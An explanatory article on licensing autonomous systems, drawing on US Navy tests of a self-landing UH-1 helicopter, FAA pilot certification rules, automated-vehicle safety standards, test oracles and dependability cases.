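# Licensing autonomous systems for safe operation before mission testing

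## How aircraft, pilots and autonomous systems are approved

Licensing an autonomous system means permitting it to operate on terms like those of a pilot's licence. An authority names the tasks the system may do and the conditions in which it may do them, and gives permission once the evidence is sufficient, without waiting for proof. Tests of how well the system achieves its purpose come afterwards. The idea responds to the difficulty that a machine that makes its own decisions can meet more situations than anyone can test. Much of the founding work comes from US military aviation, which approves aircraft and pilots by separate routes, neither of them designed for an aircraft that takes over the pilot's decisions.

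### Automation and autonomy

Cruise control in a car and a basic autopilot in an aircraft are examples of automation because they perform well-defined tasks with responses their designers fixed in advance. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a plan for research on testing autonomous systems, reserves the word autonomy for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. An autonomous system in this sense is a machine that chooses its own actions in situations its designers did not script individually. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, adds that such a system pursues its goals within "delegated and bounded authority". Machine learning is one way to build such a system.

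The US Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout is a helicopter that flies without a pilot aboard. If it loses its radio link, it goes to a point its operator chose before the flight and lands there without first examining the ground. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) analyses the flights of a helicopter that examined the ground before landing. Aurora Flight Sciences, an aircraft developer, had fitted a UH-1 with sensors and decision software under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, so that it could carry supplies to Marines in the field. The software scanned the ground with a laser, picked a landing spot, planned an escape route and broke off the approach if something moved into the way.

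### Testing a helicopter that picks its own landing site

Verification is the check that a system meets its specification. For the UH-1, the specification was a contract. The landing spot had to be a circle with a radius of 10 metres, with a further 10 metres to the nearest obstacle, on ground sloping less than 3 degrees, half the slope the helicopter can take. The software also had to detect an object the size of an 18-inch equipment case. Validation is the check that the system is right for the job, which here was to get supplies to Marines wherever they were. AIAA notes that people often use the two words interchangeably, and Costello and colleagues use "validate" for checking software against the contract.

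Most of the flight evidence for verification comes from developmental testing. Trained test pilots fly a planned set of test points, such as reaching 300 knots in level flight at 10,000 feet, each with a clear condition and a pass-or-fail result. Between December 2017 and January 2018, the UH-1 made six such flights at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. The test team set out equipment cases as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during the helicopter's approach. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings with no safety problem, exceeding the pass mark of 25 that Costello and colleagues chose for their analysis. However, the software stopped looking once it found a landing spot that met the minimum requirements, and on the first flight the safety pilot overrode two choices that satisfied the contract but were too close to a road or to people on the ground.

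In operational testing, the kind of crew that will eventually use the system operates it in realistic conditions. Whether they can do their mission with it is largely a matter of judgement. A system can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing, which is one reason US law requires only the latter.

In April and May 2018 the UH-1 flew 15 times at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, where Marines on exercise chose most of the landing zones. It made 46 autonomous landings, one of them in dust thick enough to hide the ground from the crew. But at a dirt runway where Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, as their standard procedure requires, the software classed the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot. It also ruled out ground with anything 11 inches high on it, often small shrubs and tumbleweed that a trained pilot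 would have expected the rotor's downwash to blow aside. On a flight carrying water that the Marines badly needed, the safety pilot had to switch the system off and land by hand.

Costello and colleagues concluded that the system, as programmed, was neither effective nor suitable for the mission, and that the navy would not clear it. Senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders saw the results and unanimously agreed that the system's decision-making fell short of what they expect of a pilot. This evidence has limits. The flights were part of a technology demonstration that the researchers sorted afterwards into developmental and operational phases, one experimental test pilot flew all of them, and the system refused some landings because the contract set a deliberately large safety margin. The researchers also judged that none of the software's decisions would have led to an unsafe condition.

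### One approval for the aircraft, another for the pilot

Certification is an approval authority's formal acknowledgement that a system meets specified requirements. For US naval aircraft, the authority is the Naval Air Systems Command, which issues a flight clearance, a statement that an aircraft is safe to fly within given limits. In the simplified sequence that Costello and colleagues describe, the navy sets requirements and awards a contract, then the contractor checks its software and runs simulations. Developmental tests come next, followed by operational tests and then the clearance. Flying before the clearance requires separate permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, let the UH-1 fly on an experimental certificate on condition that a qualified helicopter commander was aboard for every flight.

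Both the navy and the FAA approve aircraft on the understanding that a qualified person will fly them. In civil aviation the paperwork makes the connection explicit. An aircraft's type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design, comes with a data sheet that can fix how many pilots it needs. Where the answer is more than one, the eCFR's *§91.5 Pilot in command of aircraft requiring more than one required pilot* forbids anyone to operate the aircraft unless the pilot in command meets further requirements. (The eCFR is the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations.)

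Pilots are approved in stages. The eCFR's *§ 61.103 Eligibility requirements* (1997), still in force with amendments, requires an applicant for a private pilot certificate to be at least 17 for most kinds of aircraft and to be able to read, speak, write and understand English. An instructor teaches the required subjects, or reviews the applicant's home study, and endorses the applicant as ready for the knowledge test. The applicant then receives flight training and a second endorsement for the practical test.

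Applicants also have to log flight time. For an aeroplane or a helicopter, the eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* sets a minimum of 40 hours, including at least 20 with an instructor and 10 solo. A candidate for a single-engine aeroplane rating needs three hours of cross-country training, three hours at night with ten take-offs and ten landings, three hours flying by instruments alone, and three hours of preparation within the two calendar months before the test. Applicants can count at most 2.5 hours in a simulator towards the total, or 5 in a course at a certificated training centre.

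The practical test, or check ride, is a flight with an examiner. The eCFR's *§ 61.43 Practical tests* requires the applicant to perform the tasks in the published standards, show mastery of the aircraft and demonstrate "sound judgment". The rule does not define that term, so the examiner decides whether the applicant has shown it. An applicant who fails one area of operation fails the whole test, but the areas already passed still count for 60 days.

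A pilot's certificate does not cover every aircraft. The eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires a separate rating for each type of large aircraft, turbojet aeroplane or powered-lift aircraft (one that takes off vertically and cruises on wings). For smaller steps, the pilot needs extra training and an instructor's signature. These steps include flying an aircraft with an engine of more than 200 horsepower, a tailwheel, or a pressurised cabin for flight above 25,000 feet, and using night-vision goggles. Pilots therefore gain permission in stages, each covering specific equipment or a specific kind of flying.

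Pilots must also keep their qualifications current. Every pilot in command needs a flight review every 24 calendar months, as a legal interpretation from the FAA confirms. Under the eCFR's *§ 61.56 Flight review*, the review takes at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground. Before carrying passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, and the eCFR requires anyone who flies by instruments to have logged practice within the past six calendar months. Pilots in command of aircraft that need more than one pilot also need proficiency checks at 12 and 24 months (FAA, 2008).

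Military aviation also relies on a commanding officer's trust in the pilot, which no regulation spells out. A naval pilot has to log a minimum of flight time and show competence in the aircraft's procedures, but the commanding officer grants full qualification only after coming to trust the pilot's decisions in off-nominal conditions, meaning faults, surprises and changes outside the planned course of an operation. Costello and colleagues call this a trust process. A University of Maryland thesis, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, contrasts the clearance of the aircraft, an engineering process for reducing risk, with the qualification of the pilot, which depends largely on one person's confidence in another.

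### When the machine makes the pilot's decisions

Approving aircraft and crews separately worked well for most of the twentieth century. In a report on civil aviation that the Department of Defense quotes, the National Research Council explained that the crew supplied almost all the intelligence, so the standards for aircraft and for people were mostly independent of each other. Unmanned aircraft have not yet changed this. Fire Scout has no crew on board, but an operator is still responsible for its safe operation. As AIAA observed in 2025, aerospace systems still rely largely on people to deal with complex failures and events nobody planned for, and the usual response to an accident is to train pilots more or add design requirements.

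Neither approval covers an aircraft that makes its own decisions. The engineers' clearance leaves judgement to the pilot, and the commanding officer's designation, which does cover judgement, is given only to people. When Costello and colleagues wrote, the navy had no approved process for certifying autonomous behaviour because it had never needed one. They compare the problem with one from the 1920s and 1930s, when work on aircraft handling made little progress because it seemed unfeasible to write objective design standards for something as subjective as a pilot's needs. It is much easier to specify and check a slope limit of 3 degrees than to specify that an aircraft should recognise what a row of sandbags is for.

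More testing of the familiar kind will not close the gap alone, and the Department of Defense gave four reasons in its 2015 strategy. The first is state-space explosion, in which the number of possible situations and responses grows exponentially as conditions and interactions multiply, so testers cannot search them all. The second is unpredictable environments, which make this worse because the value of an autonomous system lies in working where nobody has tested it, among people and machines that react to what it does. The third is emergent behaviour, in which interactions between systems, or between seemingly insignificant factors, produce consequences that no designer intended. The fourth is human-machine communication. Operators and machines must hand tasks back and forth, which requires a trust that was unnecessary when certifiers could test every planned use in advance.

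Licensing would make the approval of a machine more like the approval of a pilot. The 2015 strategy already anticipated autonomous systems that establish a precedent through their past performance, much as courts build up case law, and "training" as a method of certification. Similarly, Costello and colleagues ask that a system should show it can do a task in controlled and off-nominal conditions before officials give it one that needs a pilot's judgement. The full proposal would also place a safety gate, the decision that a system may operate for stated tasks in stated conditions, before the tests of its mission performance, whereas the navy's sequence puts the clearance after them.

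Anyone who wants to issue such a licence has to define safe operation for a machine and decide how much evidence is enough when nobody can test everything. They also have to establish whether an examiner can learn as much about software from a sample of tasks as about a person, and whether anyone can judge safety before the mission is known. Finally, they need to decide how far the licence still applies after the developer changes the software.

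## What counts as safe operation

To license a machine, an authority needs a definition of safe operation that an examiner can apply. Regulators and engineers use five main definitions, and a machine can meet one but not another.

| Definition | What it measures | What it could pass | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | How bad each possible accident would be and how likely it is | A machine with a known but rare way of killing someone | Accidents that nobody thought to list |
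| Freedom from unreasonable risk | Whether the remaining danger is tolerable | A machine that causes some collisions that were impractical to prevent | Any fixed line between reasonable and unreasonable |
| Parity with a careful and competent human | Behaviour or accident record, compared with a good driver's | A machine that matches a good driver where it could easily do better | Faults that only machines have |
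| Fewer harms than humans cause overall | Crashes, injuries and deaths per mile | A car that protects its passengers well but hits more cyclists | Who suffers the harm |
| Obedience to rules or limits | Whether the machine broke any of them | A helicopter that lands beside a busy road because no rule forbids it | Situations the rule-writers did not foresee |

### Acceptable and unreasonable risk

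Military engineers usually define safety through risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, they list a system's hazards and rate each for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and for probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a level of risk. Engineers reduce the risks they can, and an official accepts what remains, with higher risks requiring a more senior official.

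Risk, in its simplest numerical form, is severity multiplied by likelihood. A fault that kills one person once in 100,000 flights causes an average of 0.00001 deaths per flight, and so does a fault that kills ten people once in a million flights. The two risks are equal by this measure, although many people would worry more about the accident that kills ten.

The likelihood of an accident is hard to estimate for an autonomous system. Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will break from records of similar bolts, but they have no comparable records for predicting how often new software will meet a situation it handles badly. Under MIL-STD-882E, they therefore assess how much control the software has over hazardous equipment, with autonomous control as the highest category. More control and worse possible accidents call for more thorough analysis and testing. This is a sensible way to allocate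 effort, but it measures the care taken with the software and doesn't estimate how often the software will hurt someone.

Road regulators often use a looser phrase. A European Union rule on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to its passengers and other road users throughout its lifetime. Manufacturers can therefore meet the requirement with some risk remaining, but they and the authorities have to work out how much is reasonable. In spring 2026 SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, suggested narrower guidance for the United Nations rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a performance problem would count only if its frequency and severity made the risk unreasonable in the conditions for which the manufacturer designed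 the vehicle. This guidance again uses severity and likelihood, but "unreasonable" still has no definition.

### Parity with a careful and competent driver

Great Britain and the United Nations both use a human driver as the benchmark. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard". Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to write principles for judging this. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of "careful and competent ...", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

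The UK government published the draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). They set the minimum at "equivalent", the lower of the two levels the Act allows. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent driving, and that a stricter British rule would add to international requirements and delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. It also considers a careful and competent driver better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious, given what the technology can do.

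Two United Nations regulations use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for safety. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members bring shared requirements into their own law. As the UK government quotes it, Regulation No. 185 requires, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The draft of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 requires vehicles to meet this benchmark and also be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

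At the start of December 2026, neither the British principles nor Regulation No. 185 was in force. The British consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the government planned to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185 in June, and UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

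The forum can establish a global technical regulation by vote, but the vote doesn't change national law. Each country then starts its own process and can decline to adopt the text if it explains why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, notes that Canada, for example, still needs domestic rules. Preparations have begun, including a workshop on 15 October about how to apply both documents in practice, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026).

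### Turning the human benchmark into a test

"Careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain (Department for Transport, *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*). A court applies it after hearing what the driver did and what the road was like, whereas an authority that licenses a vehicle has to apply it to future driving.

The UK government tries to define safe operation by listing behaviours that an examiner can observe. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. Others concern pedestrians and cyclists, emergency services and staying within the conditions the manufacturer designed the vehicle for. The last principle also limits which human drivers the vehicle can be compared with. Data on human drivers should come from similar places and from people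 who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

Britain's driving-test agency has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the framework its examiners use for people to self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, uses as its reference a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is much more specific than "competent". The British government believes that vehicles which show the right behaviours will, as a fleet, be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This assumption needs checking against what happens on the road, because a machine can drive like a good driver for an hour and still have faults that no good driver has.

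The UN approach gives manufacturers more choice. They have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, and support this with a structured argument and an account of how they manage safety. Under proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, they would also explain how they interpret the human benchmark. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess its behaviours, or combine the two, with no method presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard with different tests.

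The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected in comments to NHTSA that the draft global regulation doesn't specify the baseline driver or how to show that a system is equivalent to that driver. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable because manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. The group wants objective performance measures and pass criteria for specific traffic scenarios instead of a comparison with a driver, and it asks NHTSA to keep working with industry and researchers to develop them. An examiner could apply such measures more consistently than the "competent and careful" standard, but they would cover only the chosen scenarios.

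### Counting harms and checking rules

The UK's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles in a review that ended in 2022. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

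Being safer overall is the easiest of these to express as a number. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The UK government considered a target such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, but decided against it. Proving that a fleet had met the target would take far more driving than small British trials can provide. Accident rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are too unreliable for local comparisons.

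A more important objection for licensing is that collision figures become available only after the vehicles have driven, so the Secretary of State would not know whether a new vehicle met the target when deciding whether to authorise it. Harm counts are better suited to checking an existing licence, or to judging a system with a long record somewhere similar. They can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, so the draft principles rule out a disproportionate increase in danger for any group of road users, even if the total falls.

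Rules look easier to apply because an examiner only has to find a violation. The draft global technical regulation contained two: the vehicle's driving "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that some collisions are unavoidable because of blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. It added that traffic laws differ between places and often require discretion, and it would rather judge both requirements by whether the risk is unreasonable. The UK Act similarly requires only an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction, but the examiner then has to judge risk again.

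### Safety properties and liveness properties

A machine that never does anything can satisfy many of these definitions, because they require only that something bad never happens. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property. An example is "the helicopter never lands on a slope of more than 3 degrees". A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "the helicopter eventually delivers its cargo", is called a liveness property.

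Formally, a machine's behaviour is an endless sequence of states, called a run. A requirement P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. "Never land on a steep slope" is a safety property because nothing the helicopter does after such a landing can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P. "Eventually deliver the cargo" is a liveness property because the helicopter could still deliver it later, however long the cargo has waited.

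*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) is a proposal from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research institute that works for the US government. It says in a footnote that any claim that a system is dependable can be split into safety claims and liveness claims.

A helicopter that stays in a safe hangar with its engine off never hits an obstacle, lands on a slope or exceeds a speed limit, because its state never changes. It satisfies all those safety properties but fails the liveness property, because the cargo never arrives. Similarly, an automated car that never left its garage would cause no collisions, and none of the ten British principles requires a vehicle to reach its destination.

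Stopping is only safe in some places, though. A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard, and a helicopter that keeps delaying its landing will run out of fuel. The safety requirements for these machines must therefore include reaching a safe place. One respondent to the British call for evidence also warned that an overly cautious car could provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

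Requiring a machine to do something "eventually" also causes a practical problem, because no test of finite length can show that the machine will never do it. A deadline solves this problem. If the helicopter must land within 20 minutes, a tester can fail it if it hasn't landed by then. The requirement is now formally a safety property, although its purpose is still to make the machine useful. An authority can use deadlines to stop an applicant from passing by doing nothing.

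### The answer key, the grader and the score

Whichever definition an authority chooses, somebody has to compare the system's behaviour with it. Tate and colleagues call the mechanism for this a normative oracle. In software testing, an oracle is whatever is used to decide whether a result is right. A normative oracle assesses how desirable a system's behaviour was. Its "answer key" is the standard that separates good behaviour from bad, its "grader" is the method of comparing the observed behaviour with that standard, and its "score" is the result, which can be a pass or fail or a degree of compliance.

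Any of the five definitions can set the standard for a licensing test. If the system must drive like a careful and competent driver, a driving examiner might assess it from the passenger seat. A standard of fewer injuries than humans cause calls for a statistical comparison, with the result given as a percentage.

Oracles can also work on a much smaller scale, checking that a voltage stays within bounds or that airspeed is within 3% of its target. Tate and colleagues want developers to derive oracles from users' needs, starting with the behaviour of the whole system and working down to its parts. For instance, the claim that an aircraft will not crash into obstacles depends on the narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight. Software can do some of the grading, but some oracles will always depend on human experts' observations and opinions.

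The method works because recognising a bad outcome is often easier than specifying the best action. Tate and colleagues give the example of a vehicle crossing rough terrain, where choosing a good path may be difficult but an oracle can easily recognise that getting stuck is bad. A tester could write "do not get stuck" in the answer key, use position data as the grader and record a fail if the vehicle stops making progress. The tester would not need to know which path was best or how the vehicle chose its path.

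An oracle that looks only at outcomes will pass a vehicle that drove along the edge of a cliff and happened not to fall. Catching this requires a standard for how the vehicle should drive, which is harder to write. Tate and colleagues consider the most powerful oracles to be those that compare behaviour with an ideal response, but they accept that judging in hindsight is sometimes enough. They also acknowledge that system requirements are rarely complete and unambiguous enough for software to generate oracles from them.

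The grader must also stay independent of the machine. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. The developers built their check for misaligned data packets into the routine that handled those packets. Nobody then set a standard for that routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

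### SWEEP: a safe landing in six checks

US Navy and Marine helicopter pilots use a checklist called SWEEP (size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power) when they land on unprepared ground. Costello and colleagues used it to define a safe landing for the autonomous UH-1. They propose a flight clearance that lets the software make its own decisions within the SWEEP limits. If the software reaches a limit, it must return to behaviour that the clearance authority already knows.

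| Check | How the software handled it | Number | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Scanned the ground with a laser | Circle of 10 m radius, plus 10 m clear of obstacles | Whether a large enough spot was also a sensible one |
| Slope | Made a rough estimate from about 200 ft | Less than 3 degrees; the helicopter's own limit is 6 | How accurate the estimate was |
| Wind | Compared the helicopter's track over the ground with its control inputs | Last estimate at 50 ft above the ground | Unsteady handling in gusts within the limits |
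| Elevation | No check in these tests | None | The effect of height on available power |
| Escape route | Planned a way out before the approach and flew it if the landing spot became unsafe | No single number | Whether the helicopter could follow the planned route |
| Power | No check in these tests | The test team kept a margin of more than 5% | How the software would apply the limit |

Size was the easiest check to quantify. The UH-1's rotor blades reach about 7.4 metres from the centre, so a circle with a 10-metre radius leaves about 2.6 metres beyond the tips if the helicopter lands in the middle. The additional 10 metres increases the gap between the tips and the nearest obstacle to about 12.6 metres. (Costello and colleagues give the 10 metres as a diameter in one passage, but a circle that size would be narrower than the rotor.) Pilots judge a landing zone's size from experience, and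 sensors could measure it more exactly.

Slope also has a clear limit, but it is harder to measure. Costello and colleagues describe it as the most difficult thing for a pilot to judge from the air, and pilots often abandon a landing because the ground is not what they expected. The software also estimated slope only roughly, and the contract's wide margin left room for error.

For wind, the software used a standard flight-test technique. It worked out the wind from the helicopter's drift, checked the result against the limits and turned the nose into the wind before landing. On one flight the wind was 14 knots with gusts of 19, well within the limits. The helicopter flew safely but less steadily than it should have, so being within the wind limits does not guarantee a good landing.

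An escape route is a path, so it can't be reduced to one number. The software searched for a route with an algorithm that grows branches through the available space until one gets past the obstacles. On one flight the helicopter strayed outside its planned route because the plan did not match how the aircraft could manoeuvre. It still escaped safely, and none of the landing zones needed a complicated escape. Limits would probably be simpler to set for elevation and power, since elevation affects how much power is available and the software could refuse any landing that left too small a margin. The flights did not test this.

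The developmental tests had all the parts of a normative oracle. The contract's limits defined what counted as correct. The safety pilot judged each landing spot in flight, and the test team checked it again afterwards. The score was a pass or fail for each requirement on each flight, plus counts of landings and of approaches that the pilot had to abort because the system violated a requirement.

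The answer key was incomplete, however, because it allowed the two spots near a road and near people that the safety pilot rejected. The authority could turn that judgement into another limit by setting a minimum distance from roads and people. It could add more limits as pilots notice other problems, but each would cover only a problem that somebody has already recognised.

Costello and colleagues instead recommend a cost function, a formula the software would use to compare all the acceptable spots and pick the best one. To write it, engineers would have to decide how much extra slope to accept in order to land 10 metres farther from a road, and how that amount changes if people are standing nearby. The safety pilot could see that the two spots were poor choices without working out these trade-offs.

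## The case for a licence limited to stated tasks and conditions

The UH-1's safety pilot rejected two landing spots that had passed every written check, and testers could go on finding such gaps in the checks for years. A limited licence lets people use a machine before anyone has found them all. The authority restricts the machine to tasks and conditions for which good evidence already exists, and widens the licence as more evidence comes in. Tate and colleagues describe a detailed scheme of this kind, which they call evidence-based licensure, in their 2016 study for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

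### What the licence permits

The proposed licence is modelled on the driver's licence, which a state issues after looking at the applicant's age, driving course, road test and any earlier licences. A driver's licence covers only certain types of vehicle, so someone who may drive a car needs separate permission for a bus or a motorcycle.

New drivers face tighter limits. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues describe the rules in Maryland at the time. For the first 151 days, a new driver needed a qualified supervisor to carry passengers under 18 from outside the family. Driving between midnight and 5 a.m. also required supervision, except for work, school activities and a few other purposes. An accident or traffic offence restarted an 18-month provisional period. The American Automobile Association advised parents to go further by allowing night driving, rain, passengers and faster roads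 one step at a time. Officials and parents could choose these steps sensibly because people had decades of experience watching teenagers learn to drive, a history that few autonomous systems have.

A machine's licence would specify the permitted tasks and conditions, along with its concept of operations, meaning the plan for how people and machines share the work. The authority would often license a team of people and machines together. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, compares this to a car and its driver. The car's roadworthiness certificate doesn't cover off-road military driving, and the driver's licence doesn't cover a heavy lorry, so the pair may operate only where both permissions apply.

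IDA's licence covers effectiveness as well as safety. Tate and colleagues use "dependability" for everything users need from a system, including safety, reliability, cybersecurity and mission success, and they want confidence in all of these before the system enters service. A licence for safety alone, with mission testing afterwards, is narrower. An authority could apply the same method to fewer claims, but Tate and colleagues don't argue for separating safety from the rest or show that this would work.

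### From requirements to a licence

The scheme starts with testable requirements, and "drive safely" is too vague to test. In 2015 the Department of Defense found that developers lacked clear and consistent requirements for autonomous systems, and did not write the ones they had with verification in mind. Where people already do the job, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposes drawing a first list of requirements from the rules for licensing them. It also recommends considering the abilities that human examiners take for granted. For instance, a machine's examiner would have to check that it can tell a child from a traffic cone, which a driving examiner doesn't check in a human candidate.

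Tate and colleagues work through the requirements for an imaginary self-driving lorry. Some are pass-or-fail, such as whether the lorry stops within a set distance of a red light, and others are matters of degree, such as how late it arrives. Suitability measures record the conditions in which those results hold, including the type of road, the weather and the state of the lorry's tyres and sensors. These measures matter most for a licence because the conditions they record become its limits.

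Developers next write a dependability case for each important claim about the system's behaviour. The case consists of the claim, stated explicitly, the evidence for it and an argument that the evidence supports it. Safety engineers adopted this format when software in aviation, medicine and civil engineering became so complex that checking whether developers had followed a good process no longer seemed enough. In 2007 a National Research Council committee recommended it for critical software in general. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends it, under the name "assurance case". It advises developers to record "defeaters" (challenges that would undermine a claim) and their answers to them.

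The evidence can include proofs that the software has some property, tests of the system, documentation of how engineers built it, and its operating record in similar conditions. Earlier approvals of related claims also count, and the developer's track record might too.

Tate and colleagues also draw evidence from how a system improves during development. Engineers probably understand why the system behaves as it does if they can diagnose a fault and fix it without new faults appearing, and probably don't if three fixes in a row fail. Sensible behaviour in situations outside the earlier tests is even better evidence, because an autonomous system will meet such situations in service. A rising score on a fixed set of tests is weaker evidence, since developers may have tuned the system to pass them.

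Someone then has to argue from this evidence to a level of confidence. The argument for an ordinary machine only has to show that it will carry out its commands, but the argument for an autonomous one also has to show that it will give itself suitable commands, in time, among people and other machines that react to it. Tate and colleagues would prefer to express the confidence as a number but offer no general formula for it. The Department of Defense observed in 2015 that engineers mostly made such arguments by hand, with much subjective judgement, and often could not reuse them. Ten years later, its guidebook still listed calculating overall confidence as one of the method's difficulties.

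Finally, the authority decides whether the confidence is high enough for the risk. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) calls a system "assured" when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on the possible benefits and harms, so each decision needs its own case. Permission to fly over an empty test range, for example, needs different arguments and evidence from a safety certificate for a system in service.

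Tate also requires evidence that people will use the system correctly. A self-driving car that occasionally needs its bored driver to take over instantly can't be trustworthy, however well the software performs the rest of the time. A licence for such a car would have to cover the driver's role or exclude the situations that require a sudden takeover.

### A dependability case for avoiding obstacles

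Tate and colleagues' example of a claim, that the system will not crash into obstacles, depends on more than detecting buildings. Tate later listed ways an autonomous vehicle could hit a tree. It might fail to see the tree, fail to recognise it, fail to register that trees are impassable or plan a bad path. It might also hit it deliberately to avoid something worse. A small dependability case could have four sub-claims, each stating that one of the first four failures will not happen. A drone in wind needs a fifth, that it can follow its planned path.

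| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects the obstacle in time | Flights towards trees, buildings and cables, with a record of the distance at which the sensors first respond | Thin cables at dusk |
| It recognises the object as an obstacle | Tests on sensor recordings from places that the developers did not use for training | An unfamiliar object, such as a crane |
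| It treats the obstacle as impassable | Logs showing that its internal map marks the space as closed | Foliage that the software treats as open air |
| It plans a path around the obstacle | A proof that the planner never crosses closed space, plus simulated dead ends | An inaccurate map, which the proof assumes away |
| It follows the planned path | Flight tests that measure how far the wind pushes it off course | Gusts stronger than any in the tests |

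The argument is that a drone that does all five things won't hit an obstacle. Every collision must therefore involve the failure of at least one sub-claim. If the sub-claims fail with probabilities p₁ to p₅ each time the drone meets an obstacle, then the probability of a collision is at most

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅.

If each of the five sub-claims fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, the drone will collide at most five times in 10,000 encounters, or once in 2,000. This bound holds even if the failures tend to happen together. To guarantee at most one collision in a million encounters this way, the developers would need to show that each sub-claim fails at most once in five million, which would be hard to do with flight tests.

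A second sensor could help, but only if it fails at different times from the first. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss an obstacle once in a million encounters. Fog can impair both at once, so the case would need evidence of how they perform together in fog.

The argument also assumes that the five sub-claims cover every way of crashing. They omit a moving obstacle that enters the path after the drone has planned it. Writing the case out makes this omission easier to find, which is a good reason to write one even when the numbers are rough. The main claim must also allow for a drone that deliberately clips a tree to avoid a person.

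Engineers need instruments that record what happens inside the software so that they can test the sub-claims separately. A drone might fly safely past 100 trees even though its sensors missed ten, because those ten were not in its way. A test that counted only collisions would give the drone a perfect score. Tate argues that if the internal records show the system consistently acting for the right reasons, a certifier can be confident about its behaviour in untested situations.

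This is the strongest argument for licensing on a limited set of tests, but it holds only if engineers can read those reasons from the records. They can inspect a map that marks certain spaces as closed. An image-recognition network is much harder to inspect, and the Department of Defense warns that opaque software and AI components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios. The case for a system with such components has to rely more on its results.

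### Light winds first

Tate and colleagues use the example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights to show how the conditions on a licence could widen. Suppose its developers find that weather causes the most trouble. High winds push the drone off course and make its estimates of its airspeed and ground speed less accurate, so it might hit trees, buildings or utility poles.

The authority would first license the drone for light winds over flat terrain. It would then add either heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both. It would license the drone for general operations only after further evidence.

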